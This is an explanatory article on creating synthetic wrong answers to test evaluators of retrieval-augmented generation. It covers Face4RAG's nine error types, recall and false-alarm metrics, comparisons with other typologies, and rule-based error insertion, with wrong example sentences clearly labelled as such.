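# Synthetic wrong answers for testing evaluators of retrieval-augmented generation: hallucination, knowledge and logical errors

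## What an evaluator of retrieval-augmented answers does and why it is tested on wrong answers

In question-answering systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds documents relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. An evaluator is an automatic method that judges whether the answer is consistent with the documents. To learn which mistakes an evaluator misses, researchers create synthetic wrong answers by rewriting correct ones so that each contains one chosen kind of error, then count how many the evaluator flags.

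*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) describes two weaknesses of a language model working alone that retrieval can repair: it cannot answer questions about events after its training, and it has difficulty memorising facts that its training text seldom mentions. But retrieval does not guarantee that the model keeps to the retrieved text. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), people checked biographies written by PerplexityAI, a commercial system with a search engine, against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 71.5% of the facts in the biographies, although copying the right Wikipedia page would have earned a perfect score.

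### True answers and supported answers

An evaluator judges an answer against the retrieved text, which is called the reference. Agreeing with the reference is different from being true. In an example from *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024), a news text about Taylor Swift wrongly gives the title of her album *1989 (Taylor's Version)* as *1988*. An evaluator of consistency should pass an answer that repeats "1988", which is false but matches the text, and flag one that silently corrects the title to "1989", which is true but not supported by the text.

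A reader of a RAG answer about law, for example, wants the retrieved passages to justify the answer, and a claim absent from those passages lacks that support even if it is true. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers measure hallucination detection, classifies statements as supported by the evidence, contradicted by it or undetermined. Evaluators of consistency normally count both contradicted and undetermined statements as errors. *Face4RAG* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2024), the central benchmark on this subject, does the same. It is a Chinese-language test set from the company Ant Group, built to test evaluators on nine types of error.

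### Kinds of evaluator

An entailment classifier is a fairly small model that takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, SummaC, which pairs every sentence of a document with every sentence of its summary, keeps the highest entailment score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores. Classifiers take little compute to run, but they can be weak on statements that the source neither implies nor contradicts. In tests on summaries of clinical trials, *Faithful by Design* (2026) warns that a sentence describing a drug mechanism absent from the trial record may still score high, because nothing in the record contradicts it.

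A general-purpose language model can also serve as the judge. The researcher gives it the reference, the answer and a description of the task, and asks for a verdict or a score. Es and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate answers from 0 to 10 on a set built from 50 Wikipedia pages. Given two answers, it rated the one people considered more faithful higher in 72% of cases. Their own method, which splits the answer first, did so in 95%. Judges have since improved. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found that a single carefully written prompt to Claude Sonnet 3.5 did slightly better than five other methods on their new test set, TRIVIA+, although none of the five splits the answer first.

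Those pipelines split an answer into smaller claims and check them against the reference, because long answers mix good and bad material, often within one sentence. The best-known pipelines differ in what they count as a claim and how they check it.

- FActScore splits the answer into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and checks each fact separately. The score is the share of facts that a chosen source supports.
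- RAGAS, the method of Es and colleagues, has a language model extract a set of statements *S* and then decide for all of them, yes or no, whether the reference supports them. If *V* is the set of supported statements, the faithfulness score is *F* = |*V*| / |*S*|. An answer with ten statements, nine of them supported, scores 0.9.
- RefChecker, which Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *RefChecker*, introduced, turns the answer into triplets of the form (entity, relation, entity) and labels each one as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The checker may be a large language model or a small entailment classifier, so the families of evaluator overlap.
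- FELM cuts the answer into segments of text and asks a language model to judge them together and list the faulty ones. The name also belongs to the data set that came with the method: 847 ChatGPT responses in 4,425 hand-labelled segments, according to *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025).

The approach is still in everyday use. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) scores its systems with RAGAS running on GPT-5.1 and asks them for one-sentence answers, partly because the splitting step adds variance.

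In a test by Gharsallah and colleagues, an evaluator that split answers into separate facts did better than one that judged them whole. They corrupted 100 correct answers in four steps of rising severity and measured how closely each evaluator's score followed the damage, with −1 as the ideal correlation. The evaluators compared each answer with a known correct answer rather than with retrieved documents. Llama 3.3 70B reached −0.74 when it judged whole answers. When the same model only split the answers and an entailment classifier gave the verdicts, the correlation was −0.83. Most of the damage consisted of changed dates, names and details, which suits a method that examines facts one at a time. Splitting can discard the logical links between facts, so this method may miss errors in those links.

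### Recall and false alarms

A test set for an evaluator contains positive samples, which are answers fully consistent with the reference, and negative samples, which are answers with at least one inconsistency with it. (Some papers, including Chen and colleagues', instead use "positive" for the answers with errors.) Recall on an error type is the share of negative samples of that type that the evaluator flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of positive samples that it wrongly flags.

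Suppose a test set has 50 correct answers (positive samples) and 100 wrong ones (negative samples). Of the wrong answers, 60 add information that the reference lacks and 40 reverse a cause and its effect. The evaluator flags 57 of the 60 additions, 16 of the 40 reversals and 10 of the 50 correct answers. Its recall is 95% on additions and 40% on reversals, and its false-alarm rate is 20%. Its overall recall of 73% doesn't show that it misses most of the reversals.

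Recall means little on its own, because an evaluator that flagged everything would have perfect recall. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot on questions that the supplied text only partly covers, found a similar problem with RAGAS. All 20 hand-labelled responses scored below 1, so counting any score below 1 as a flag caught all 15 responses with added claims but also flagged the five clean ones. No other threshold separated the two groups. RAGAS had counted things such as advice, arithmetic on figures in the text and the sentence "I don't have that information" as unsupported. The paper does not call this a fault in RAGAS, which measures whether a response stays within its context, but admitting ignorance was the right behaviour for these questions.

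False alarms matter most where errors are scarce. *HalluPeer* (2026) reports a detector that found all 20 real errors in a set of 1,161 human-written reviews of scientific papers, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the detector also flagged about 250 sound ones, or more than twelve for each real error. Evaluators may also disagree on which sound answers to flag. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) used two language models to judge text generated from structured data, and found that they agreed where there were real errors but that each elsewhere raised false alarms that the other did not.

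### A score describes an evaluator together with a benchmark

The invented evaluator above has an overall recall of 73% only because 40 of the 100 negative samples reverse a cause. Had the number been 10, with 90 additions, the same evaluator would have scored 89.5% without any change in its abilities. Belikova and Rykov build this dependence into a general formula:

$$S(d;B)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,E,\ell)\sim D_B}\left[\mu_B(\hat{\ell},\ell)\right],\qquad \hat{\ell}=\Pi_{B\leftarrow d}\big(d(x,y,E)\big)$$

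Here *d* is the detector, or evaluator, and *B* is the benchmark. Each test item is drawn from a distribution *D<sub>B</sub>* and consists of an input *x* (the question), an output *y* (the answer), the evidence *E* (for RAG, the reference) and the correct label *ℓ*. The operation Π<sub>*B*←*d*</sub> converts the evaluator's output *d*(*x*, *y*, *E*) into the kind of label the benchmark uses. The metric *μ<sub>B</sub>* compares the converted label with the correct one, and 𝔼 is the average over items. The score is therefore the average agreement between the evaluator's converted verdicts and the benchmark's labels, over the answers in this particular benchmark.

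Recall on a type is a special case in which *D<sub>B</sub>* contains only negative samples of that type and *μ<sub>B</sub>* is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. The conversion Π is easy to overlook but can decide the result. For example, one choice of Π flags RAGAS scores below 1, and another flags scores below 0.8. A reported accuracy of 90% therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the evaluator. Belikova and Rykov conclude that scores from two benchmarks are directly comparable only if the benchmarks are sufficiently alike in what they count as an error, the unit they label, the metric, the conversion and the mix of items.

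### Where the errors come from

The mix of items depends heavily on how the errors got into the answers, and Belikova and Rykov distinguish three origins.

Natural errors are those a model makes in ordinary use, which people then find and label. RAGTruth is the usual example for RAG. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as containing responses by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama models and others in question answering, summarisation and data-to-text tasks, with manual labels for four types of error. Natural errors are the closest to those an evaluator will see in use, but nobody controls their number or type.

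Models also produce semi-natural errors themselves, but researchers create conditions that make these errors likely. The PsiloQA benchmark withholds the text that a model needs to answer the question. HaluEval-Wild selects real user queries that tend to cause models to make errors. The kinds of errors that these conditions provoke are therefore overrepresented.

Test designers create synthetic errors on purpose, so they can choose the types of error and balance the number of each. HADES alters words in existing text, and HaluEval has a language model produce wrong answers. But the method used to create the errors may leave traces that reveal which answers are wrong.

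The line between natural and semi-natural errors is not sharp. Chen and colleagues present the errors in TRIVIA+ as natural because no one altered the models' answers. But they kept only questions on which one model's answer shared very little wording with the known correct answer, so that annotators would find enough errors to justify their time. That selection moves the set somewhat closer to semi-natural by Belikova and Rykov's definition.

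### The case for writing errors on purpose

One argument for synthetic errors is that any particular kind of error is rare in natural RAG answers, even though errors overall were common in 2024. Xu and colleagues had six language models answer the same 200 questions from references, and between 27.5% (GPT-3.5) and 47% (a Chinese version of Alpaca) of each model's answers were inconsistent with the reference. Logical errors appeared in only 6.96% of the inconsistent answers, or about 30 answers out of 1,200, spread over several types and six models. That leaves too few cases to estimate an evaluator's recall on each type, since with five cases, one extra miss lowers recall by 20 percentage points.

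Models also differ in the errors they make, so a test set drawn from one model may lack errors that another makes. In the same data, GPT-3.5 made no errors of cause, condition or inclusion, while Alibaba's Qwen made all three kinds, though the published percentages imply only five such errors by Qwen. Larger counts support the difference in the most common category, untraceable content, which made up 78% of GPT-4's errors and 58% of Qwen's. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) likewise found that the mix of errors varied with both the model and the source of the prompts.

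Min and colleagues provide better evidence that this matters for evaluators. They compared automatic estimates of FActScore with human scores. An estimator that combined a small Llama model with a second check on word likelihoods came within 0.4 percentage points of the human score for ChatGPT's biographies but was 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI's. An estimator that used ChatGPT with retrieval was 6.8 points off for ChatGPT's biographies and only 0.8 points off for PerplexityAI's. Someone who tested the estimators on only one system's answers would therefore have chosen the less accurate one for the other system.

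Labelling natural errors is also expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography in 2023, because each one contained 26 to 41 facts to look up. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators over two rounds and found that a single annotator was still right only about 77% of the time, so they collected up to six votes per sample. A designer who inserts an error knows from the start what is supposed to be wrong and where. This saves only some of the work, since a language model asked to introduce an error may fail to do so, and Xu and colleagues still had 12 people check the labels of their synthetic answers.

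Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) made an earlier version of the argument from control in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*. They were testing language models rather than evaluators, and objected that facts sampled from a model's own output may under-represent rare or specialised ones. They therefore generated false variants of statements from a trusted body of text. Face4RAG applies the same idea to evaluators. Its synthetic part has 1,299 answers, about 70% of them negative. The proportions of the error types do not depend on the errors an answering model happens to make, although the wording depends on GPT-4, which wrote them. Chen and colleagues argue that injected errors in general are easier to detect than natural ones. Xu and colleagues did not rely on injected errors alone in Face4RAG, whose second half consists of the 1,200 answers from the six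 models.

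## The three error categories and their types

Xu and colleagues sort the ways an answer can disagree with its reference into three categories. A hallucination error is content that has no source in the reference, even if it is true. A knowledge error misstates what the reference contains. A logical error, which they call a logical fallacy, asserts a relation that the reference does not support, such as a cause, a condition or a wider scope. The categories contain nine types in total, with one for hallucination errors and four each for knowledge and logical errors.

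Other papers use the word "hallucination" differently, and many apply it to every kind of inconsistency. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose to reserve it for wrong answers that a model gives without expressing doubt. A true sentence that is missing from the reference is not a hallucination by their definition, but it clearly is one in Face4RAG. They examined papers with the word in their titles at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

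### Origin in a reading examination

The typology derives from the reading section of China's National College Entrance Examination, in which candidates read a text and judge whether several statements about it are correct. Xu and colleagues consider this essentially the same task as evaluating RAG answers. Because candidates compete for university places, the wrong statements are hard to spot, and they contain many kinds of errors.

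An example in the paper's appendix uses a text by Wan Ming on blue-and-white porcelain of the Ming dynasty. According to the text, this porcelain had its golden age in the Yongle and Xuande periods, at the time of Zheng He's voyages to the Western Seas. Contact between Chinese and foreign civilisations turned Chinese porcelain from single-coloured to many-coloured, and blue-and-white ware is an example of a traditional society moving from uniformity to diversity. Candidates judge four statements:

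- Zheng He's voyages stimulated the production, sale and technical improvement of porcelain. This is correct.
- Factors such as local raw materials brought a new phase, in which the porcelain's development had nothing to do with foreign cultures. This is a contradiction.
- People often think of Ming society as conservative, but the porcelain's styles show that it was relatively open and progressive. The paper labels this a conceptual substitution.
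- The mixing of civilisations made porcelain many-coloured and thereby drove society towards diversity. This is causal confusion, since the porcelain in the text illustrates the change in society and does not bring it about.

The verdict on the correct statement depends heavily on having the whole reference. The excerpt printed in the paper omits the middle of the text. The rest says only that the voyages and the golden age coincided, followed by the question of whether that was chance. An evaluator with only this excerpt would have good reason to flag "stimulated" as an added causal claim.

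Examiners are good at inventing subtle errors, but language models may not make the same ones. Xu and colleagues say the examination inspired them but do not describe how they derived the nine types from its questions.

### The nine types on one example

The following reference is invented:

Among 400 nurses surveyed, those on night shifts slept 5.5 hours and those on day shifts slept 7 hours. Night-shift nurses also drank more coffee. A nurse needs a doctor's referral and a year of night work to join the sleep programme.

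A correct answer would be: "Night-shift nurses in the survey slept 5.5 hours, compared with 7 for day-shift nurses, and drank more coffee. A nurse who wants to join the sleep programme needs a doctor's referral and a year of night work." For each error type, the table gives a wrong version of one sentence from this answer.

| Type | What the wrong answer does | Wrong version |
|---|---|---|
| **Hallucination error** | | |
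| Hallucination | Adds content that has no source in the reference | Night-shift nurses drank more coffee and took more sick leave. |
| **Knowledge errors** | | |
| Contradiction | Conflicts with the reference | Night-shift nurses drank less coffee than day-shift nurses. |
| Entity inversion | Makes two entities trade places | Night-shift nurses slept 7 hours and day-shift nurses 5.5. |
| Conflation | Combines subjects, predicates or objects so that the meaning changes | To join, a nurse needs a doctor's referral for a year of night work. |
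| Conceptual substitution | Replaces a concept with a different, possibly related one | To join, a nurse needs a doctor's diagnosis and a year of night work. |
| **Logical errors** | | |
| Overgeneralization | Applies a detail about one group to a broader group | Hospital staff on night shifts slept 5.5 hours. |
| Causal confusion | Reverses cause and effect, or adds a cause where there was none | Night-shift nurses slept less because they drank more coffee. |
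| Confusion of necessary with sufficient conditions | Treats requirements as if meeting them were enough | Any nurse with a doctor's referral and a year of night work can join. |
| False inclusion | Presents one thing as a part, member or example of another without support | The 400 nurses surveyed were members of the sleep programme. |

The error about conditions is probably the hardest to see. A condition is necessary if the result can't happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the result. In the reference, the referral and the year of night work are necessary. The reference leaves open whether the programme has other requirements or a limited number of places, so a nurse who meets both conditions might still not get in. People often hear "you need A and B" as "A and B are enough", so a lenient reader could accept the wrong version.

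Xu and colleagues give an easier example of this type. A scholarship requires good grades, good conduct and participation in social practice. The wrong version omits the last requirement and says that students with good grades and good conduct can receive the scholarship. An evaluator could flag that omission without distinguishing necessary from sufficient conditions.

The example of false inclusion keeps every content word and depends on a single connective. In the correct version, exercise improves the heart and lungs, strengthens muscular endurance and increases resistance to fatigue. In the wrong version, exercise improves the heart and lungs, "such as" by strengthening muscular endurance, so the other two benefits become examples of improving the heart and lungs.

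When building their synthetic answers, Xu and colleagues added a tenth label, "other logical fallacy", for faulty connections that fit none of the four logical types. They prompted GPT-4 to insert an arbitrary logical error anywhere in the answer. In the nurse example, such an error could be "Night-shift nurses slept less even though they drank more coffee", which implies that coffee should have lengthened their sleep. The paper's percentages work out to 43 answers with this label among about 905 negative samples.

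### Where the types overlap

Several of the wrong versions could also fit a second label. Swapping the hours of sleep is an inversion, but it also contradicts the reference. Replacing "nurses" with "hospital staff" is an overgeneralization, but it also substitutes one concept for another. The reference doesn't contain the cause given in "because they drank more coffee", so that version also meets the definition of a hallucination error.

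These overlaps arise because the typology mixes two kinds of description. "Hallucination" and "contradiction" describe whether the reference lacks a claim or conflicts with it. The other seven names describe how the claim differs from the reference, such as by an exchange, a merger, a replacement, a wider scope or a new link. A claim that differs in any of those seven ways must also be absent from the reference or in conflict with it, so it also counts as a hallucination or a contradiction.

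Two wrong answers with the same meaning can even seem to belong to different types because of their wording. "Night-shift nurses drank less coffee than day-shift nurses" looks like a contradiction because it reverses a comparison. "Day-shift nurses drank more coffee than night-shift nurses" looks like an inversion because it swaps the two groups. The type therefore partly reflects the edit that produced the error, and an evaluator that judges meaning should treat both sentences alike.

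Some of the paper's own examples do not fit neatly into one type. The overgeneralization example changes a sentence about spiders coming out at night into one about insects. Spiders are not insects, so strictly this would count as a conceptual substitution, although many people loosely class them together. In the contradiction example, an energy drink that relieves fatigue becomes one that increases it. The wrong answer in the Chinese original also changes "vitamins, minerals" to "elements, microorganisms", which the English translation omits. An evaluator could mark that answer wrong because of the microorganisms and miss the contradiction.

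The paper gives definitions and examples but no rule for choosing when more than one type fits. One possible rule is to ask the following questions about a wrong claim, in order, and stop at the first yes.

1. Is the only fault an unsupported cause, condition, inclusion or other logical link between things that the reference mentions? Label it causal confusion, confusion of conditions, false inclusion or other logical fallacy, according to the link.
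2. Does the claim use only elements of the reference but arrange them wrongly? Label it entity inversion if two elements have traded places, and conflation if the claim merges things that the reference keeps apart.
3. Does the claim extend something in the reference to a broader group? Label it overgeneralization.
4. Does the claim deny or reverse something in the reference, or change a figure? Label it contradiction.
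5. Does a different concept stand where the reference has another? Label it conceptual substitution.
6. If every answer so far is no, label it hallucination.

The questions run from specific descriptions to general ones. If the question about contradiction came first, the swapped hours of sleep would be classed as a contradiction, and the inversion type would be almost empty. The rule also separates two kinds of invented cause. "They slept less because they drank more coffee" links two facts from the reference, so it is causal confusion. "They slept less because the wards were noisy" adds noise, which the reference never mentions, so it is hallucination. This fits the paper's definition of causal confusion as adding a causal link between two segments that have none.

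Any such order is a convention, and it hides an answer's second label. The annotators of Face4RAG's real answers evidently sometimes chose more than one label, because the shares of inconsistent answers in the three categories add up to 109%. For the synthetic answers, the prompt fixes the type in advance. Recall on "contradiction" therefore depends on which errors the designers assigned to neighbouring types.

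In two data sets with other typologies, annotators had more trouble agreeing on the type of an error than on whether there was one. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had three people label each sentence of machine-written news summaries. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual and 0.39 on the type of error in sentences that all three considered wrong. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, annotators agreed in 75.1% of cases on whether a sentence had an error and in 60.3% on its exact type.

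Language models also struggle to name types from definitions alone. *HalluPeer* tested seven models on sentences from reviews of scientific papers, after a language model had inserted nine kinds of error. The best score without training was 0.33 on macro-F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and weights all nine kinds equally. After training on labelled examples, a small Qwen model reached 0.86. The categories are evidently regular enough to learn, at least when the same procedure inserted the errors in the training and test data.

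*HalluPeer* tries to remove overlaps between its fine-grained types before inserting any errors. Several language models compared the types in pairs and narrowed 86,800 pairs to 434 that overlapped heavily. Human experts then decided which of these to merge. The resulting list is cleaner than Face4RAG's, but this method depends on the models noticing the overlaps.

### How other typologies divide the same errors

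Five other typologies cover much of the same ground, and they differ in what they were built for.

- FRANK, from Pagnoni and colleagues, draws on linguistics. It separates errors inside a single statement, errors in the links between statements and content that a reader cannot verify.
- FAVA-Bench comes from *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*. Its annotators judged answers against evidence from the web, with no fixed reference. Belikova and Rykov list it among sets with injected errors, but its test answers are real outputs of ChatGPT and Llama 2, and the injected errors went into training data for a detector.
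- RAGTruth, from Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, crosses two questions: whether content conflicts with the retrieved text or merely lacks a basis in it, and whether the error is evident or subtle.
- TofuEval, from Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TofuEval*, covers summaries of long interviews and council meetings. The team took over an earlier list and added types for faulty reasoning and for opinions stated as facts.
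- HalluPeer has nine top-level categories, adapted from earlier work, which branch into 205 fine-grained types such as "citation year substitution".

The table compares the five with Face4RAG. The third column is based on comparing their definitions with Face4RAG's, and some cases could be read differently.

| Typology | Types | Face4RAG distinctions it merges or drops | Distinctions that Face4RAG lacks |
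|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | Relation, entity, circumstance, coreference, discourse link, out of article, grammar | Inversion and substitution are both entity errors; causal errors share a type with wrong order in time | Wrong time or place; pronouns with a wrong antecedent; meaningless grammar |
| FAVA-Bench | Entity, relation, contradictory sentence, invented, subjective, unverifiable | Inversion and substitution can both be entity errors; errors of logical reasoning are out of scope | Three kinds of unsupported content: invented things, opinions and unverifiable facts |
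| RAGTruth | Evident conflict, subtle conflict, evident baseless information, subtle baseless information | All four knowledge errors are conflicts if they contradict the text; logical errors have no type of their own | How easy the error is to notice |
| TofuEval | Extrinsic information, mis-referencing, opinion as fact, reasoning error, tense or modality, contradiction, nuanced meaning shift | Inversion and conflation can both be mis-referencing; causal errors share a type with wrong arithmetic | Opinion as fact; "could" turned into "has" |
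| HalluPeer | Number, entity, false concatenation, attribution failure, overgeneralization, reasoning error, hyperbole, temporal, context-based meaning | Swapped, wrong and inserted noun phrases are all entity errors; errors of cause and condition share a type | Exaggeration; wrong or missing attribution; misread idioms |

Belikova and Rykov describe the correspondences among these typologies as many-to-many, meaning that one type in one list can match several in another, and vice versa. The nurses example shows this in both directions. The claim that coffee shortened their sleep is a discourse link error in FRANK, a reasoning error in TofuEval and HalluPeer, and most naturally subtle baseless information in RAGTruth, whose definition covers inferred details. FRANK's entity error covers the swapped hours of sleep, the diagnosis in place of a referral and arguably the widening from nurses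 to hospital staff, which are three types in Face4RAG.

The error about conditions could fit even more categories. Its wrong version changes "needs" to "can", so it could count as TofuEval's modality error, or fall under FRANK's circumstance error or HalluPeer's temporal category, both of which cover modality. It could also count as faulty reasoning. No conversion table could settle which category applies, because that depends on whether the annotator looks at the verb or at the inference.

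The data sets also use different standards of judgement, so the same sentence can be an error in one and correct in another, even when their type names match. If an answer says that the nurses' coffee contained caffeine, that is an error under RAGTruth's rules because the reference doesn't mention it, but correct under FAVA-Bench's rules because the web supports it.

Merging error types is common elsewhere too. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which compiled error types from several papers on dialogue summaries, calls the existing lists largely unstandardised. It mentions one that counts both wrong predicates and wrong circumstances as entity errors.

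Merging error types under one label can hide a large weakness in a detector. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) presents a detector that marks faulty passages, and reports its character-level recall on RAGTruth by error type. Recall was 75.8% for evident baseless information and 82.9% for subtle cases, but only 15.8% for evident conflicts and 18.3% for subtle ones. In the question-answering part of the data, the detector found only 14% of the conflicting text. A single label for every inconsistency would have hidden this, because baseless characters outnumber conflicting ones there by about twelve to one and the pooled recall works out at roughly 83%. The paper suggests that baseless content stands out because it often contains information found nowhere in the input, whereas a conflict can reuse the input's own material.

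RAGTruth's four labels were enough to reveal that weakness, but they would not reveal a failure specific to causes or conditions, because those errors get the same labels as added details of every kind. Face4RAG's finer division of logical errors is useful for this reason, even if its types are not clearly separated.

### Whether true additions should count as errors

Face4RAG counts any content without a source in the reference as a hallucination error. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tried a more lenient scheme. Eleven people, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, labelled summaries that ten language models had written from short passages. The team chose passages whose summaries had caused popular automatic detectors to disagree, and the final set has 660 summaries. Annotators could give a doubtful piece of text one of three labels.

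- Questionable text is not clearly an error, and people may disagree about it. A train that was 2 hours and 45 minutes late becomes "almost 3 hours" late.
- Benign text is clearly unsupported, but common sense, world knowledge or reasoning backs it, and a reader would accept it. From the price of Tesla's Model S, a summary concludes that Tesla makes the car.
- Unwanted text is clearly wrong in a way a reader would not accept. It either contradicts the passage or adds something that the passage does not support and that is not factual.

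For the nurses, "nearly 6 hours" in place of 5.5 would be questionable, and the remark that coffee contains caffeine would be benign.

Counting the lenient labels, questionable and benign, as errors changed the models' ranking considerably. When only unwanted text counted, GPT-4o had errors in 39.3% of its summaries and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 44.3%. When questionable and benign text also counted, GPT-4o had the higher rate, 65.6% against 62.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fourth place among the ten models to joint seventh, because about a fifth of its summaries contained benign additions but nothing worse. These rates are for 2024 models on deliberately difficult material.

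When Bao and colleagues scored automatic detectors on FaithBench, they counted unwanted and questionable text as errors, but not benign text. An evaluator that flags the caffeine remark is therefore wrong on FaithBench but correct on Face4RAG.

The main argument for strictness, from Niu and colleagues, is that language models often get details wrong when they add them from memory, partly because that memory is out of date, and that the instructions in RAG applications usually forbid unsupported facts. A reader who has only the documents also cannot tell a true addition from a false one. But readers often welcome a little background, and an evaluator that flags "Tesla makes the Model S" will annoy its users, who may then ignore its warnings.

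The lenient scheme is hard to apply because someone must decide what counts as common knowledge. FaithBench's examples are inconsistent on this. One passage discusses *Finding Dory*, its director and its screenplay, and a summary described it as a film, which the annotators called benign. Another passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases as of 22 February 2020, in every province of China and more than two dozen other countries. A summary described these as cases of a disease, and the annotators called that addition unwanted because it could not be inferred with certainty. However, the date and the number make this inference about as safe as the one about the film.

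Annotators also agreed less when benign and questionable text were included. Bao and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.748 for the labels "consistent" and "unwanted" alone, 0.679 when benign text was counted as consistent, and 0.58 when questionable text was added as a separate class. These values come from after a second round in which the annotators discussed their disagreements. In the first round, agreement was as low as zero in places.

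Niu and colleagues probably have the best solution for testing evaluators of consistency. In RAGTruth, they label unsupported but possibly true content as an error and separately mark it "implicit_true", so users can compute recall with or without such cases. The Face4RAG paper describes no such mark. If an evaluator has low recall on Face4RAG's hallucination type, users can't tell from the score alone whether it misses fabrications or just tolerates common knowledge.

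### Whether the nine types are complete

Annotators of Face4RAG's real answers could choose "other errors" when no type fitted. They did so for one of about 440 inconsistent answers (0.23%), an answer that ChatGLM3 generated. Xu and colleagues take this low share as a sign that the typology is comprehensive and complete. One case in 440 makes a true share above about 1.3% unlikely, so sampling error is not the main worry.

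The weakness is that the annotators chose labels with the nine types already in front of them. People in that position tend to stretch a familiar category before they decide that nothing fits. The low figure shows that the annotators could place nearly every error they noticed, but not that they would have drawn up the same categories without the list or that they placed the errors consistently.

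Two of the types, contradiction and hallucination, also make the list complete almost by definition. Any claim that the reference does not support either conflicts with it, which is a contradiction, or has no basis in it, which is a hallucination. A typology with only these two types would leave "other" just as empty, though it would not cover inversions or causes separately. The list's completeness therefore does not support the seven finer types.

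The four logical types do not cover every logical error. Xu and colleagues added "other logical fallacy" to the synthetic set because logical connections are so varied, and GPT-4 wrote dozens of errors of this type. Yet the annotators gave that label to none of the real answers. The six models may have made no such errors, or the annotators may have given them other labels or missed them.

Annotators may have missed some errors, which would then go unclassified. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's original labels with a refined version, which adds 3,540 faulty passages across 1,546 changed cases. In 676 of those cases, the original annotators had marked nothing. Of the additions, 38.6% are unsupported generalisations, 25.4% are inconsistencies of number or logic, and 17.5% are inferences stated as fact. In one,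 an illness that affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, becomes an illness that affected "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another 10.3% of the additions fitted none of the paper's four named patterns. If Face4RAG's annotators overlooked similar errors, logical errors would be among the most likely to be missed, and the 0.23% would not include them.

Pagnoni and colleagues made the same argument for FRANK in 2021, where "other" made up about 1% of errors. However, they excluded from that count the sentences on which all three annotators chose different categories, which are plausibly the ones that fit the typology worst. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* avoids part of the problem by excluding logical and numerical reasoning from its scope. *HalluPeer* dropped the "other" category from its source's taxonomy because inserting an error requires choosing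 a specific kind, and its limitations section says that the taxonomy is not exhaustive.

A stronger test would have annotators describe each error in their own words before they see any list. Tang and colleagues came close. Their annotators judged each sentence consistent or inconsistent and explained every inconsistency in writing, and the error types were assigned separately. The resulting types include opinions stated as facts and changes of modality, as when a ruling that could allow students to graduate becomes one that has allowed it. Face4RAG could classify both as contradictions or hallucinations, so its "other" category would stay empty. But an evaluator that regularly mistook opinions for facts would show only slightly lower recall on those two broad types, with nothing to indicate the cause.

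## Turning a correct answer into a wrong one of a chosen type

Producing a wrong answer of a chosen type takes five steps. In an example from Face4RAG, the correct answer is that silkworms spend 25 to 32 days between hatching and spinning a cocoon, 15 to 18 days as a pupa and 1 to 3 days as a moth.

1. Choose a question, a reference and an answer that the reference fully supports.
2. Find a place where the chosen type can apply. Entity inversion needs two things of the same kind that can trade places, and this answer has three durations.
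3. Make the edit. The silkworm now takes 15 to 18 days to reach the cocoon and spends 25 to 32 days as a pupa.
4. Confirm that the edit produced the intended error and no other. The swapped durations conflict with the reference, and because their sum is unchanged, the rest of the answer still makes sense.
5. Label the answer as inconsistent and as an entity inversion, and preferably record where the edit is.

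A rule, a person or a language model can edit the correct answer. The choice affects the cost and the range of errors that can be introduced, but many failures come from searching poorly for a place to edit or not checking the edited answer carefully enough.

### Edits by rule

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues used rules to create training data for FactCC, a classifier they introduced in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019). Their program takes a sentence from a news article as a claim about that article, then negates it or swaps an entity, a number or a pronoun. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), a replacement entity comes from the same article and a replacement pronoun from the same group of pronouns. The program also paraphrases sentences to get correct examples.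 The examples need no human labels, because the operation used to make each one determines whether it is labelled correct.

The results can be absurd. In one of the paper's examples, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which a reader can see is wrong without opening the article.

*GO FIGURE* (2020), by Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, prevents this by sorting entities by kind, so that a place replaces a place and an organisation replaces an organisation. Its rules also give some control over the type of error. The program takes the replacement from the source document to create an error that misuses the source's own material, or from the whole collection of documents to create one that introduces outside material. These correspond roughly to Face4RAG's knowledge and hallucination errors, respectively. However, the collection includes the source document, so some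 of the supposedly outside material will come from it unless the program excludes that document's entities.

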